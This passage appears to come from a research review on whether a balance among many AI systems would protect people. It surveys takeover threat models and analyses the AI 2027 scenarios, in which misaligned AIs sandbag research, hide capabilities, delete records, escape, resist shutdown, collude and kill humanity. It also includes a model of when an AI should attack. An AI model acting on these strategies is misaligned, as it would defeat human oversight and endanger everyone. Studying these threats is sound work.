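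A model can report its own copies when that is its job. In Anthropic's study of automated researchers, the monitor caught agents cheating even though they ran on the same model as it did. The monitor was told to look for cheating and had somewhere to send its findings, whereas the agents in the July attack had exercises to finish and saw no easy way to contact anyone. Developers could test how much these conditions explain the difference in behavior by giving agents a clear reporting channel and a standing instruction to use it, then letting them discover other agents breaking the rules.

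## Would a balance among AI systems protect people?

If no AI system dominates, and the weaker systems neither stand aside nor join the strongest, the result is a balance of power in which any system that tried to take control would face the rest combined. That balance protects the systems that belong to it, but people may be too weak to belong, so it might do nothing for them (Premise 5).

In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took a piece of Poland, partly to keep the balance among themselves after Russian victories over the Ottoman Empire. By 1795 Poland no longer existed, while all three powers survived. Siam survived between Britain and France partly because both found it useful as a buffer, but such protection lasts only as long as it suits the strong powers. People would be safer if some of the AI systems cared about them.

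### A tenth of the power

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, whose Lag-Attack-Defense model addresses whether one AI system would defeat all the others, also ask which outcome people should hope for. Suppose each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system wins, there is a 10 percent chance that it shares those values. If a large population survives instead, about a tenth of the systems in it should share them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the large population, because some of its systems would advocate for people, and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

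How much better this is depends on how much power the advocates need. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein refer to a "critical mass" but don't quantify it. The table shows the chance of reaching each of three possible levels if all systems are equally powerful and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned.

| Share of power needed to protect people | 1 system | 10 systems | 100 systems |
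|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Having many AI systems makes the outcome more certain, but not necessarily better. If a twentieth of the power is enough to protect people, they are almost sure to be safe among 100 systems. If it takes a fifth, they would have a better chance with a single winner. Where attack is much easier than defence, as may be the case in biology, even nine-tenths might not be enough.

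The independence assumption is doubtful too, because developers share data and methods. If one shared method determines whether every system is aligned, 100 systems give people the same 10 percent chance as one. If there is a 50 percent chance of this and a 50 percent chance that the systems are independent, the 98 percent in the table falls to 54 percent. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* adds that shared failures are hard to notice, because when many similar agents make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation to a person watching them.

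To protect people, the AI systems also have to be aligned with people in general. A system that faithfully serves one company or one dictator might count as misaligned from everyone else's point of view.

### Keeping the tenth

Even if a tenth of the systems start out on people's side, competition could shrink that share. The researcher Beren Millidge describes how this could happen in a January 2026 essay on whether the future will have one ruling AI or many. An AI that devotes some of its effort to helping people has less left for expansion, so AIs that devote none will outgrow it.

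How fast this happens depends on how much growth the helpers give up. Suppose they begin with a tenth of all power, and caring for people lowers their growth rate by a fraction *s*. Each time their rivals double their power, the helpers' power grows by a factor of only 2^(1−*s*).

| Growth given up for people (*s*) | Helpers' share after 10 doublings | After 50 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.4% | 7.3% |
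| 10% | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.3% | under 0.001% |

The helpers lose very little if looking after people costs little, as it probably would in a much larger economy. After ten doublings, an economy is about 1,000 times its original size, so everything the world produces today would be about 0.1 percent of it. The helpers would also keep growing in absolute terms, and people could become far richer even as the helpers' share shrank. The shrinking share becomes dangerous if the rivals can use their greater power to take what the helpers have, or if growth stops and one side can gain only at the other's expense.

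Millidge also describes how AIs' values could drift even if all the AIs grew at the same rate. The AIs would keep learning from one another, and even if their values changed at random, almost any change would take them further from what people want.

However, he points out that a world with many AIs gives people more than one attempt. If the first advanced AI turns out badly, developers can learn from it and build a better second and third. He doubts that researchers in 2015 could have figured out how to align a system like GPT-4 without having seen one, and says that developers managed it reasonably well after a few years of trial and error. The 10 percent might therefore rise with practice. But later attempts help only if people still control how new systems are trained, and if there are many AIs, they might design most of their own successors.

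### When AI systems fight

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that humanity might also become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict among AIs. They accept that if such conflict is likely enough, people might be safer taking the one-time gamble on a single winner.

Suppose that a population of AIs would keep people safe unless a war broke out and killed them. If a single winner has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, many AIs are safer until the cumulative chance of war passes 90 percent, which takes about 230 years at a 1 percent chance of war each year. If a single winner has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, many AIs are safer for only about ten years. The case for many AIs is therefore much stronger for someone who expects alignment to fail.

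AIs at war would have little reason to target cities themselves, but they would attack the power stations, communications and factories that people also depend on. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a "flash war" that nobody intends. Two countries each use AI to watch the other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate with everything it has. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but they have instructions to retaliate and the system gives them false information, with the same result. More reliable detectors would make this less likely, but Critch argues that the disaster also requires two sides that keep the peace by threatening annihilation. A balance of power among AIs might rest on similar threats.

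### A few large AIs or a very large population

Millidge distinguishes a world with a handful of large AIs from one in which AIs copy themselves until they run short of energy. He compares the first to multiplayer strategy games, where players ally against anyone who gets too far ahead. The players tend to end up in two evenly matched blocs that fight for the rest of the game. He adds that real AIs might escape the stalemate by agreeing to share the universe in proportion to their power.

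Neither ending is good for people, because endless war between two blocs endangers bystanders and a division in proportion to power gives almost nothing to those with almost no power. If there are only five AIs and each has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, there is also a 59 percent chance that people have no advocate. But if one of the five does care about people, it can act on that concern, because its position is fairly secure and no slightly more ruthless copy is ready to replace it.

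A very large population would almost certainly include some advocates, but they would be under constant pressure to stop helping. When AIs can multiply freely, they bid up the price of energy and land until the least profitable copy barely covers its costs. An AI that gives something away might then be unable to cover its own. Millidge thinks a population with enough aligned members could contain the others, much as societies contain criminals, provided that attacking isn't much easier than defending. But that comparison assumes a law-abiding majority, which is far more than one in ten.

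If these arguments are right, people would do best with a fairly large number of independent AIs that couldn't copy themselves at will. Somebody would have to enforce the limit on copying, so this arrangement depends on law.

### Law among stronger agents

Hanson has long argued that law is a better safeguard than values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people expect to have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. He argues that if robots kept the peace with people through the same law they used with each other, people could live comfortably on their savings in a very rich world.

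*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues that this settles for too little, because trading with the world economy is worth far less than having a world economy devoted to pleasing you. That is surely true if anyone can build such an economy. Hanson's answer in *Chalmers Reply #2* concerns feasibility. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and all their successors, would keep benign values. Hanson thought it would take far less control to have each generation pay the next to honour particular loyalties, under contracts that courts enforce.

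A commenter on Hanson's post objected that property is only a convention, which raises the question of why much stronger agents would respect it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* sets out the simplest calculation, by which they wouldn't. They would gain by taking a person's property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, is more than the value of anything the person might produce with it. AIs could put almost anything people own to better use, so by this test people would lose nearly all of it.

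The test leaves out how the theft would affect everyone else's confidence in the law. The blogger Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs that held property under the same law as people would be reluctant to take people's share, because their own property might be taken next. Suppose people own 1 percent of everything and the AIs own the rest. If the AIs seized that 1 percent and divided it in proportion to what they already had, each would be about 1 percent richer. An AI should refuse if it thought the precedent raised its own chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. This argument implies that people are safer if they own little, because the AIs would gain less by taking it.

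But the AIs would need to believe that taking from people might lead to taking from AIs. Guive's example is Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who supported Hitler at first and turned against the regime when it targeted Christians of Jewish descent in his own congregation. His case also shows how late people can be to see a precedent. The line between humans and AIs would also be unusually clear. The United States took most of its land from Native Americans while its courts protected settlers' property, and few settlers concluded that they would be next.

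AIs may have a better reason to worry than the settlers did, because newer models will probably be more capable than they are. An AI that wants to keep its property after it is obsolete needs a law that protects the weak from the strong. It could still prefer a law that protects obsolete AIs but not people, but it would have to trust its more capable successors not to exclude obsolete AIs as well.

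Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, proposes fitting AIs into the framework of voluntary exchange that people already use. Its model is the United States Constitution, which gives each official limited powers and sets institutions against one another to prevent tyranny rather than achieve an ideal. If every participant is small compared with the rest, each has an interest in keeping the framework. Foresight Institute admits that the arrangement could fail if one participant grew nearly as large as the rest of the world combined.

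The U.S. Constitution is a less reassuring model for a weak third party. It counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in Congress, which gave slave states more power, but it gave enslaved people no vote. Its checks and balances mainly protected people who already had political power. People would therefore want to secure votes, vetoes and ownership for themselves while they still write the rules. Foresight Institute similarly recommends strengthening people's own position rather than weakening AI systems.

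### Making peace pay

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a legal change that would give AIs a stake in peace. They argue that current law leaves people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer peace to war. The payoffs in this table are invented to show the structure, and people's payoffs are listed first.

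| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AIs keep the peace, people get 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If the AIs attack, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. The AIs face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the basic private-law rights that companies have, to make contracts, hold property and sue. If trade under these rights adds 2 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace, then peace is worth 5 to each side, and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. The rights would therefore make peace possible, but they wouldn't guarantee it, because each side still does better to attack if it expects an attack. With these numbers, keeping the peace is worthwhile only if each side thinks the other is more than 50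 percent likely to do so.

People would also need something to sell. Foresight Institute relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by specialising and buying the rest from others. Suppose an hour of an AI's time produces either 1,000 units of research or 100 repairs, and an hour of a person's time produces one unit of research or one repair. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each repair it does, so it gains by buying repairs from a person for less than that.

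This shows that trade is possible, but not that people could earn a living from it. If an hour of AI time costs a dollar, nobody will pay a person more than a cent for a repair. Scarce chips would keep AI time expensive for a while, but AIs can build more chips. American farms and cities used more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915, and most of their work disappeared within fifty years once engines became cheap. Unlike horses, people can own land, shares and power stations, and live on the income. So in the long run, the proposal protects people mainly through what they own, and people who own nothing would depend on others to share with them.

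AXRP's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses whether companies could still profit from building AIs that have rights. If an AI kept its own earnings, its developer would have less reason to build it, and companies might lobby hard against a law granting AIs these rights.

### Losing control without a fight

People might also lose control to AIs that keep the peace and obey the law. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with AI systems that become very good at whatever is easy to measure. An automated police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by suppressing complaints. A financial adviser can increase clients' wealth on paper while the clients lose any real control over it. People fix the measures until doing so becomes too complicated without AI. They may never all agree that something has gone wrong, since many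 of them really are getting richer.

Competition among AIs could help protect people if some AIs profited by exposing others, as short sellers do when they uncover fraud at a company. But customers would have to be able to tell true accusations from false ones. If they can only compare the results each AI reports, they will choose the one that hides its failures best.

In the second half of the story, some systems have learned to seek influence. They are hard to weed out because doing good work is an excellent way to gain influence, so they score well in training. They behave as long as people could recover from a breakdown. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes so much disruption that people could no longer recover, and one automated system after another stops cooperating. This can happen without a conspiracy, because each system can respond on its own when its incentives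 change.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of riots shows how hard it would be to predict mass defection among AI systems. Suppose there are 100 systems. One will defect at the first disturbance, another once one system has defected, another once two have, and so on. A single disturbance then leads all 100 to defect. If the second system waits for two defections instead of one, only the first ever defects, even though an inspector would find the two populations almost identical.

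Christiano takes little comfort in having many AI systems, because he thinks a messy, distributed world gives systems that seek influence more openings. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. In that scenario, people couldn't reverse the change, because almost everyone active in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose reversing it.

Critch's stories go further, since no system in them needs to want influence. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Anyone can lead, and if one person wanders off, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up. In his "production web", companies hand management to software because they would otherwise fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and sell people excellent goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to argue in court that they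 do harm. Countries that impose strict rules on them lose business to countries that don't. Eventually the companies use up farmland, water and air that people need and machines don't. Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and with banks that keep up instead of falling behind, and it ends the same way.

In the fastest version, three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories. To avoid fighting, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own. They keep the balance among themselves, as the three powers that partitioned Poland did, but people still die out.

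It is not obvious why this would happen if each company's AI served its shareholders, who need air and water like everyone else. An aligned AI could warn them, or spend the company's money on keeping them alive. Perhaps the owners would gradually give up control themselves. A board that meets its AI chief executive every week may find that rivals who meet theirs once a year move faster, so it meets less often, even though it wishes they would all slow down. That is plausible, but it explains a loss of control better than it explains extinction. As the growth table shows, a company could set aside 1 percent for its owners' survival and hardly fall behind. Critch's ending therefore requires either competition so fierce that companies can't spare even 1 percent, or AIs that are somewhat misaligned.

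Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) why owners and voters might be so weak. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today largely because they need people. Companies need workers, and wages pay for most of what companies sell. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who can refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers. Once AI systems can fill all these roles, people might still vote and choose what to buy, but institutions would no longer be under pressure to respond.

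Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to listen to their citizens less, which gives some idea of how a fully automated state might treat people. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so institutions that exist before the money arrives may survive it. But Norway still needed its citizens to work and pay taxes, and a fully automated state would not.

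Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the economy, the state and culture could keep one another in check. To make up for people's economic weakness, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depended on them for revenue, so they would have less political power. Companies can also buy political influence, as the tobacco industry did for decades, so a failure in one area tends to spread to the others.

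*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment might instead cause a political revolt or an economic crisis that, if it came early enough, would stop this progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to prosper for some time first, which would weaken the motive to revolt until AI-run police could prevent a revolt.

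They recommend tracking how much control people still have, for example by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money these systems spend without supervision. Income figures alone would not reveal the problem, because people's incomes could keep rising long after they stopped making the decisions.

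## How written scenarios play the contest out

Several researchers have written the contest out as a month-by-month story with fictional companies and AI systems. Most of the arguments so far take one premise at a time. Karnofsky estimated how many copies of an AI might run without saying what they would do first or who would notice, and Christiano's failure stories leave out most of the dates and decisions. A single detailed scenario has to specify who leads, who holds the chips, what the other AI systems do and how governments react.

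A scenario is therefore a good test of whether the premises fit together. If the author has to make somebody behave strangely to reach the ending, the argument has a gap. A scenario is much weaker evidence of how likely its ending is, because every added detail makes a story less likely to come true, even as it makes the story easier to imagine. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all ten is about 11 percent. The ending itself could be more likely than that, because other paths might lead to it.

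In a comment on *AGI Probably Not 2027*, a defender of scenarios calls them a helpful thinking tool and asks critics to write their own, so that readers can compare one scenario with another. The three scenarios below end very differently, mostly because of a few assumptions that are easy to miss among the details.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025), probably the best-known scenario, by repeatedly asking what would happen next and starting over many times until they found the result plausible. They describe much of it as guesswork. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the world in AI. Its main foreign rival, the Chinese company DeepCent, steals one of OpenBrain's models and is two months behind by September 2027. OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 10 percent.

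That month OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. About 300,000 copies run at 50 times human speed, and they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, a two-month lead is worth more than eight years of ordinary research.

Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. OpenBrain is about to have Agent-4 design the next model, Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to it, and doesn't try to escape.

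An older and weaker model, Agent-3, finds the first evidence against Agent-4. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment research when Agent-3 adds random noise to them, as they might if they had been putting effort into doing it badly. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Kokotajlo and colleagues, however, think it very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4.

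The evidence is circumstantial, and OpenBrain's leaders fear losing to China. A committee of ten people from the company and the government decides whether to keep using Agent-4 or slow down. It votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so the endings differ by two people's votes.

If they continue, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 as it planned. OpenBrain still has Agents 2, 3 and 4 watching the new model, but Agents 2 and 3 can't keep up with it and Agent-4 is on its side. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the American president refuses because his side is winning. By 2028 Agent-5 is advising most of the government. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, makes the same case about America in Beijing. Each AI gains control of its own country's new weapons.

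The two AI systems then propose a peace treaty. Both countries agree to replace their AI with a successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about everyone but serves the two systems that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

The leading AI never has to defeat its rival in this ending, because its lead is only about three months by the end of 2027 and the two systems would rather share the world than fight over it. The story therefore gives little support to premise 2. Its outcome depends on premise 4 and on the assumption that the only other system strong enough to matter is also misaligned.

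### The ending in which people win

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share. The half a million copies then have to write to one another in English, and weaker models that are fast enough to read all of it search for lies. The company also restores versions of Agent-4 from earlier weeks, isolates them and asks each the same questions about its research. They can't agree on a story, so they contradict one another, and their answers reveal that Agent-4 had learned how to read the inside of a neural network and had hidden this so that it could control its successor. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

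This is the clearest example in these scenarios of weaker AI systems helping to stop a stronger one. They succeed because people still control the hardware and can cut the copies of Agent-4 off from one another and question them separately. This would have been much harder after Agent-4 had spread to computers that OpenBrain didn't own.

OpenBrain loses its lead by stopping Agent-4. Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, writes its reasoning in plain English but speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. DeepCent catches up. The president then forces the other American companies to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share to 50 percent of the world's total, five times China's share. OpenBrain uses this advantage to build an aligned model and then regain its lead.

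In July 2028, DeepCent's AI secretly tells OpenBrain's that it doesn't care about China and would betray the country in exchange for a good enough deal. The two systems agree that the American side will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent's AI will get the rest. They again design a Consensus-1 to enforce the deal, with a public treaty as a decoy. People survive and prosper, though the Oversight Committee that runs the project holds enormous power over everyone else.

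This time, the agreement with a misaligned AI is good for people because their own AI is aligned and has more computing power. But the story reaches that point only because Agent-4 lets people switch it off.

### Do the defenders stand still?

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, accepts most of the *AI 2027* scenario for the sake of argument but disputes the part where everyone dies. His main objection is that the leading AI gains almost unlimited powers while everybody else's defences stay about where they are today. Even the bad ending of *AI 2027* includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and technology for uploading a human mind to a computer. Buterin argues that a civilisation that could do all this ought to have a good chance of stopping a virus. He concludes that if both sides had AI superpowers, killing everyone with biological weapons would be far from certain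 to work. He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion.

He concedes that people probably couldn't deploy some of the defences he has in mind quickly today, but he thinks the story should allow the defenders the same few years of extraordinary progress as the attacker.

One reply is that a superintelligence would find a better method than any its critics can think of, so it doesn't matter much whether a particular plan would fail. This has some merit, since Kasparov's opponents could predict that he would win without being able to predict his moves. But a person could defend almost any ending this way, and the reply assumes that some winning method exists, which is part of what Buterin doubts.

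According to shanzson, in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, Kokotajlo agrees that people could build more defensive technology if AI arrived later than in the scenario. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to be about speed, which was also the main issue in the Lag-Attack-Defense model.

In the story, there seems to be no opposing side by 2030, which is a stronger reply. Consensus-1 and its predecessors invented the cures, and they also run the factories, advise the governments and control the weapons. Better medicine doesn't help much if the AI that makes it is also planning the attack. For both sides to have superpowers, somebody would have to keep an independent, well-behaved AI of similar ability, and in this ending nobody does.

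Some defences, such as air filters installed in 2027, would still be working in 2030 whoever was running the government. They might save many lives, but they probably wouldn't return control to people, because AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping it. By the time of the biological attack, the AI has already won through persuasion, useful work and a treaty. Buterin's objection would change the ending more if the defences against persuasion were in place before the committee voted.

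### Rivals one month behind

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two of the main assumptions in the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027. OpenBrain now has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that trail it by only a month, and Agent-4 resists shutdown. Kokotajlo, in his comments on the new scenario, calls it a flaw in AI 2027 that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

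The author, Steven, also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. In this version, the public recognizes the danger of AI early, after NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check from hospital software to speed it up, and four patients die. In response, Congress requires companies to hand over their best models for security tests.

When OpenBrain researchers begin to suspect Agent-4, it escapes by helping Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, which is easy because it runs much of OpenBrain's security. Copying itself onto the internet would have left it with few computers and no allies. DeepCent gives the stolen copy to its own model, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and after talking to Agent-4 in secret it agrees to cooperate. They mix hundreds of thousands of copies of each model throughout DeepCent's systems, so that each depends on the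 other. Deep-1 learns enough from Agent-4 to become nearly as capable, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

American officials in AI 2027 briefly worry that an AI could ally with their government's rivals. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare such an alliance to that of Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital with a small force and came back to destroy it with the help of the city's local enemies. An AI that couldn't defeat a government alone might do it with the help of that government's rivals.

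### When two AI systems examine each other

A leaked memo then leads the president to order that Agent-4 and Elara-3, the model Elaris developed, examine each other for misalignment. The government runs both on isolated computers, cut off from their other copies, and gives each the other's memory and records. In a week, the two models carry out hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to design.

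Elara-3 is aligned, and correctly becomes confident that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 is more capable and has already deleted the most incriminating records. It also draws attention to everything odd that Elara-3 has done. The human experts who read both AIs' reports can't be sure which to believe, and conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned.

This scenario is a detailed version of Karnofsky's problem of the child and the two adults. The weaker system detects the stronger one's misalignment but can't prove it. People act anyway, because the president decides he can't let a system run if it is probably misaligned. If he had demanded proof beyond a reasonable doubt, Agent-4 would have stayed in charge of American AI research.

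The shutdown only partly succeeds. China freezes its copy of Agent-4 too, but by then the model has copied itself to other computers around the world. In November it publishes itself openly and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The United States offers 15 percent of its AI computing power to governments that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4. Some put it in charge of drones and missiles.

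These governments know they can't fully trust Agent-4, but they fear American domination more, and Agent-4 is their only chance of having an AI that the US doesn't control. People therefore do much of what keeps the misaligned AI running.

### The settlement

By late November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 percent, and they expect it to fall because the United States has far more computing power and Elara-3 will soon overtake them. They encourage a crisis, which ends with an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre and nuclear threats from Russia and China. When the United States declines to escalate, they contact Elara-3 and propose a deal.

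The agreement gives Deep-2 50 percent of space and Agent-4 25 percent. Elara-3 gets the remaining 25 percent on behalf of the United States and its allies, and can do as it likes with Earth. A new Consensus-1 will enforce the agreement. It must run on most of the world's AI chips, and making chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 percent of AI computing power so that nobody can cheat by training a better model. They gradually restore it once inspectors have other ways to check what the computers are doing.

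These are strange terms for the stronger side to accept. If the two misaligned systems have a 10 percent chance of winning everything by force, fighting is worth no more than 10 percent of space to them, and bargaining theory suggests that they should take any offer above that, yet they get 75 percent. Elara-3 gives up roughly a 90 percent chance of everything for a guaranteed quarter. Leaving aside the damage from a war, that makes sense only if all of space is worth less than about 1.1 times as much to Elara-3 as a quarter of it.

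The scenario's explanation is that Elara-3 cares about the people who would die in a war and is as cautious as the people it represents, while its opponents are willing to gamble. Both points are reasonable, since a failed takeover with biological weapons could still kill billions, and most people would probably see little difference between a quarter of the universe and all of it. But even a very cautious negotiator might have offered 20 or 30 percent first. An aligned AI known to fear war is in a weak bargaining position and may need a way to commit itself to refusing bad terms.

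Kokotajlo finds the sequence of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have broken out. He still takes the story seriously because similar reversals happen quite often in the role-playing exercises his group runs. The author also admits that the deal might well have collapsed, and that he let it hold partly because the alternative was harder to model.

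### Advantages on each side

In his comments on the scenario, the author lists two advantages for aligned AI systems and two for misaligned ones. The first is that an aligned system can argue truthfully for its own alignment, while a false story has to fit a growing body of evidence. He says this helps "in the limit", but in his story a week of testing isn't long enough.

An aligned system can also expect support from people once they work out which system to trust. Their support helps the system more than truth does, because people can give it computing power. Elara-3, for example, begins well behind Agent-4 but overtakes it after the president gives Elaris most of OpenBrain's chips.

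A misaligned system, however, doesn't mind causing harm, so it can use whichever kind of attack is hardest to defend against. The author thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have taken over this way if they had had more time before Elara-3 overtook them. A misaligned system can also act without permission. Agent-4 secretly helps criminals so that frightened governments will hire it to fight crime, whereas Elara-3 would at least have had to ask Elaris first.

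The first three of these depend on time. Truth and human support become more useful as people gather evidence and move chips around, and an attacker needs time to prepare. The outcome of this scenario therefore depends on there being an aligned rival close enough behind to catch up within about two months.

As the author points out, a closer race makes an aligned rival more likely. It also makes a misaligned one more likely. If three companies each have an independent 20 percent chance of building an aligned system, the chance that at least one system is aligned is 49 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single company. But the chance that at least one is misaligned rises from 80 to 99 percent. The author says that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of his group.

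### When waiting is dangerous

Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027, but it waits because people might still manage to switch it off. It has time to wait because its only serious rival is months behind. In a third scenario, where many early and flawed AI systems all fight one another, waiting is a mistake.

In this scenario, every system wants to fill the universe with something different, so each one threatens all the others as well as people. No system is strong enough to take over immediately. Each could gain power by waiting, but more rivals would appear in the meantime, including newer versions of the same product. If a developer replaced a system that wants red paperclips with a version that wants blue ones, the original system would get none of what it wants.

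A simple model shows what such a system should do. Let P be its chance of defeating humanity if it attacks now, and N the number of AI systems, itself included, that would then fight over the result with equal chances. Its chance of final victory is P/N. If P starts at 1 percent and grows by a factor of *a* each year, while N starts at 1 and grows by a factor of *b*, that chance after *t* years is

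0.01 × (*a*/*b*)^*t*,

until P reaches 100 percent and can't grow any more. The table shows two examples.

| Years of waiting | *a* = 2, *b* = 1.5 | *a* = 1.5, *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.1% |

In the first example, the system should wait between six and seven years, until it is sure of defeating people, and then attack. In the second, its chances only get worse, so it should attack immediately even though it will almost certainly fail. The starting value of P doesn't affect this choice, so an AI that knows it is weak may be the first to attack.

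If most early systems were in the second position, people would see a long series of failed attacks. Whether that is good news depends on what people learn from the failures. If each attack has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63 percent. If people instead respond to each failure by halving the next attacker's chance, the chance that any attack succeeds never rises above about 2 percent.

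The rivals might also help people directly. If one system came close to winning, all the others would have a strong reason to stop it, and then the next one that got ahead. They would oppose people only over measures that threatened all of them, such as turning off the electricity grid. Some systems might try to gain time, for example by getting a rival to carry out an attack bad enough to make people stop building new AI.

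The scenario's outcome depends on the assumption that the systems can't make binding agreements, which it supports with a prisoner's dilemma. If two systems both wait, each gets a payoff of 50. If one attacks first, it gets 51 and the other gets 10. If both attack, each gets 20. Whatever one system does, the other does better by attacking, so cooperation breaks down.

That result is fragile, because a system gains only one point by betraying a partner that waits. Any penalty larger than one point would remove the temptation, and so would merging the two systems, as Wei Dai suggests. For example, a system that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue ones could agree to make 70 percent of them red and 30 percent blue. But the scenario is about early and flawed systems, which might be unable to verify such an agreement.

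Agent-4 differs from these systems mainly because it knows how to make its successor share its goals, so being replaced doesn't threaten it. An AI that can't do this, because it understands alignment no better than its developers do, has a reason to act before the next version arrives. Its difficulty with alignment could therefore give people a warning, though the warning might be violent.

### What makes the endings differ

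The table compares the scenarios, with the two endings of AI 2027 in separate columns.

| | AI 2027, race | AI 2027, slowdown | One month apart | Battle royale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over nearest rival | Two to three months | Lost, then regained | One month, then lost | Small, with new rivals arriving |
| Who holds the computing power | OpenBrain 20%, China 10% | OpenBrain 50%, China 10% | Mostly the United States | Many developers |
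| Is a leading AI aligned? | No | Yes, after the shutdown | Yes, Elara-3 | Not assumed |
| Can AIs bind themselves? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| How people respond | Ignore the warning | Stop and rebuild | Shut Agent-4 down, but other countries host it | Learn from failed attacks, or don't |
| Result for people | Extinction | Most of space | A quarter of space | Unclear |

The size of the lead explains less than one might expect. OpenBrain's misaligned AI leads by about two months at the time of the vote in both endings of AI 2027, yet people die in one ending and prosper in the other. Computing power matters more, because it lets an aligned system that starts behind catch up. But computing power helps people only if they take it away from the misaligned system in time, as they do in the scenarios in the second and third columns but not in the first.

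Binding agreements allow misaligned systems to stop fighting each other. If such agreements are possible, it matters most whether a capable AI represents people in the negotiations. Without them, people can hope that the AI systems will hold one another back, but they have to survive the attacks.

The first three columns all end with a Consensus-1, but this is weak evidence that a contest between AI systems tends to end in a treaty, because the January 2026 scenario took the idea from AI 2027 and Kokotajlo helped choose the events in both. The January 2026 scenario's author tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which it protected many nations, and ran into problems with each. He says he doesn't know whether this is an interesting fact about the world or a failure of his imagination.

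How people respond in these scenarios is also a guess. One commenter on the January scenario doubts that four deaths in a hospital would change anyone's mind about AI, and thinks it would take about 10,000. If the commenter is right, the government would have had less power to act when the memo about Agent-4 leaked, and the story might have ended more like the first column.

### How the International AI Safety Report treats the question

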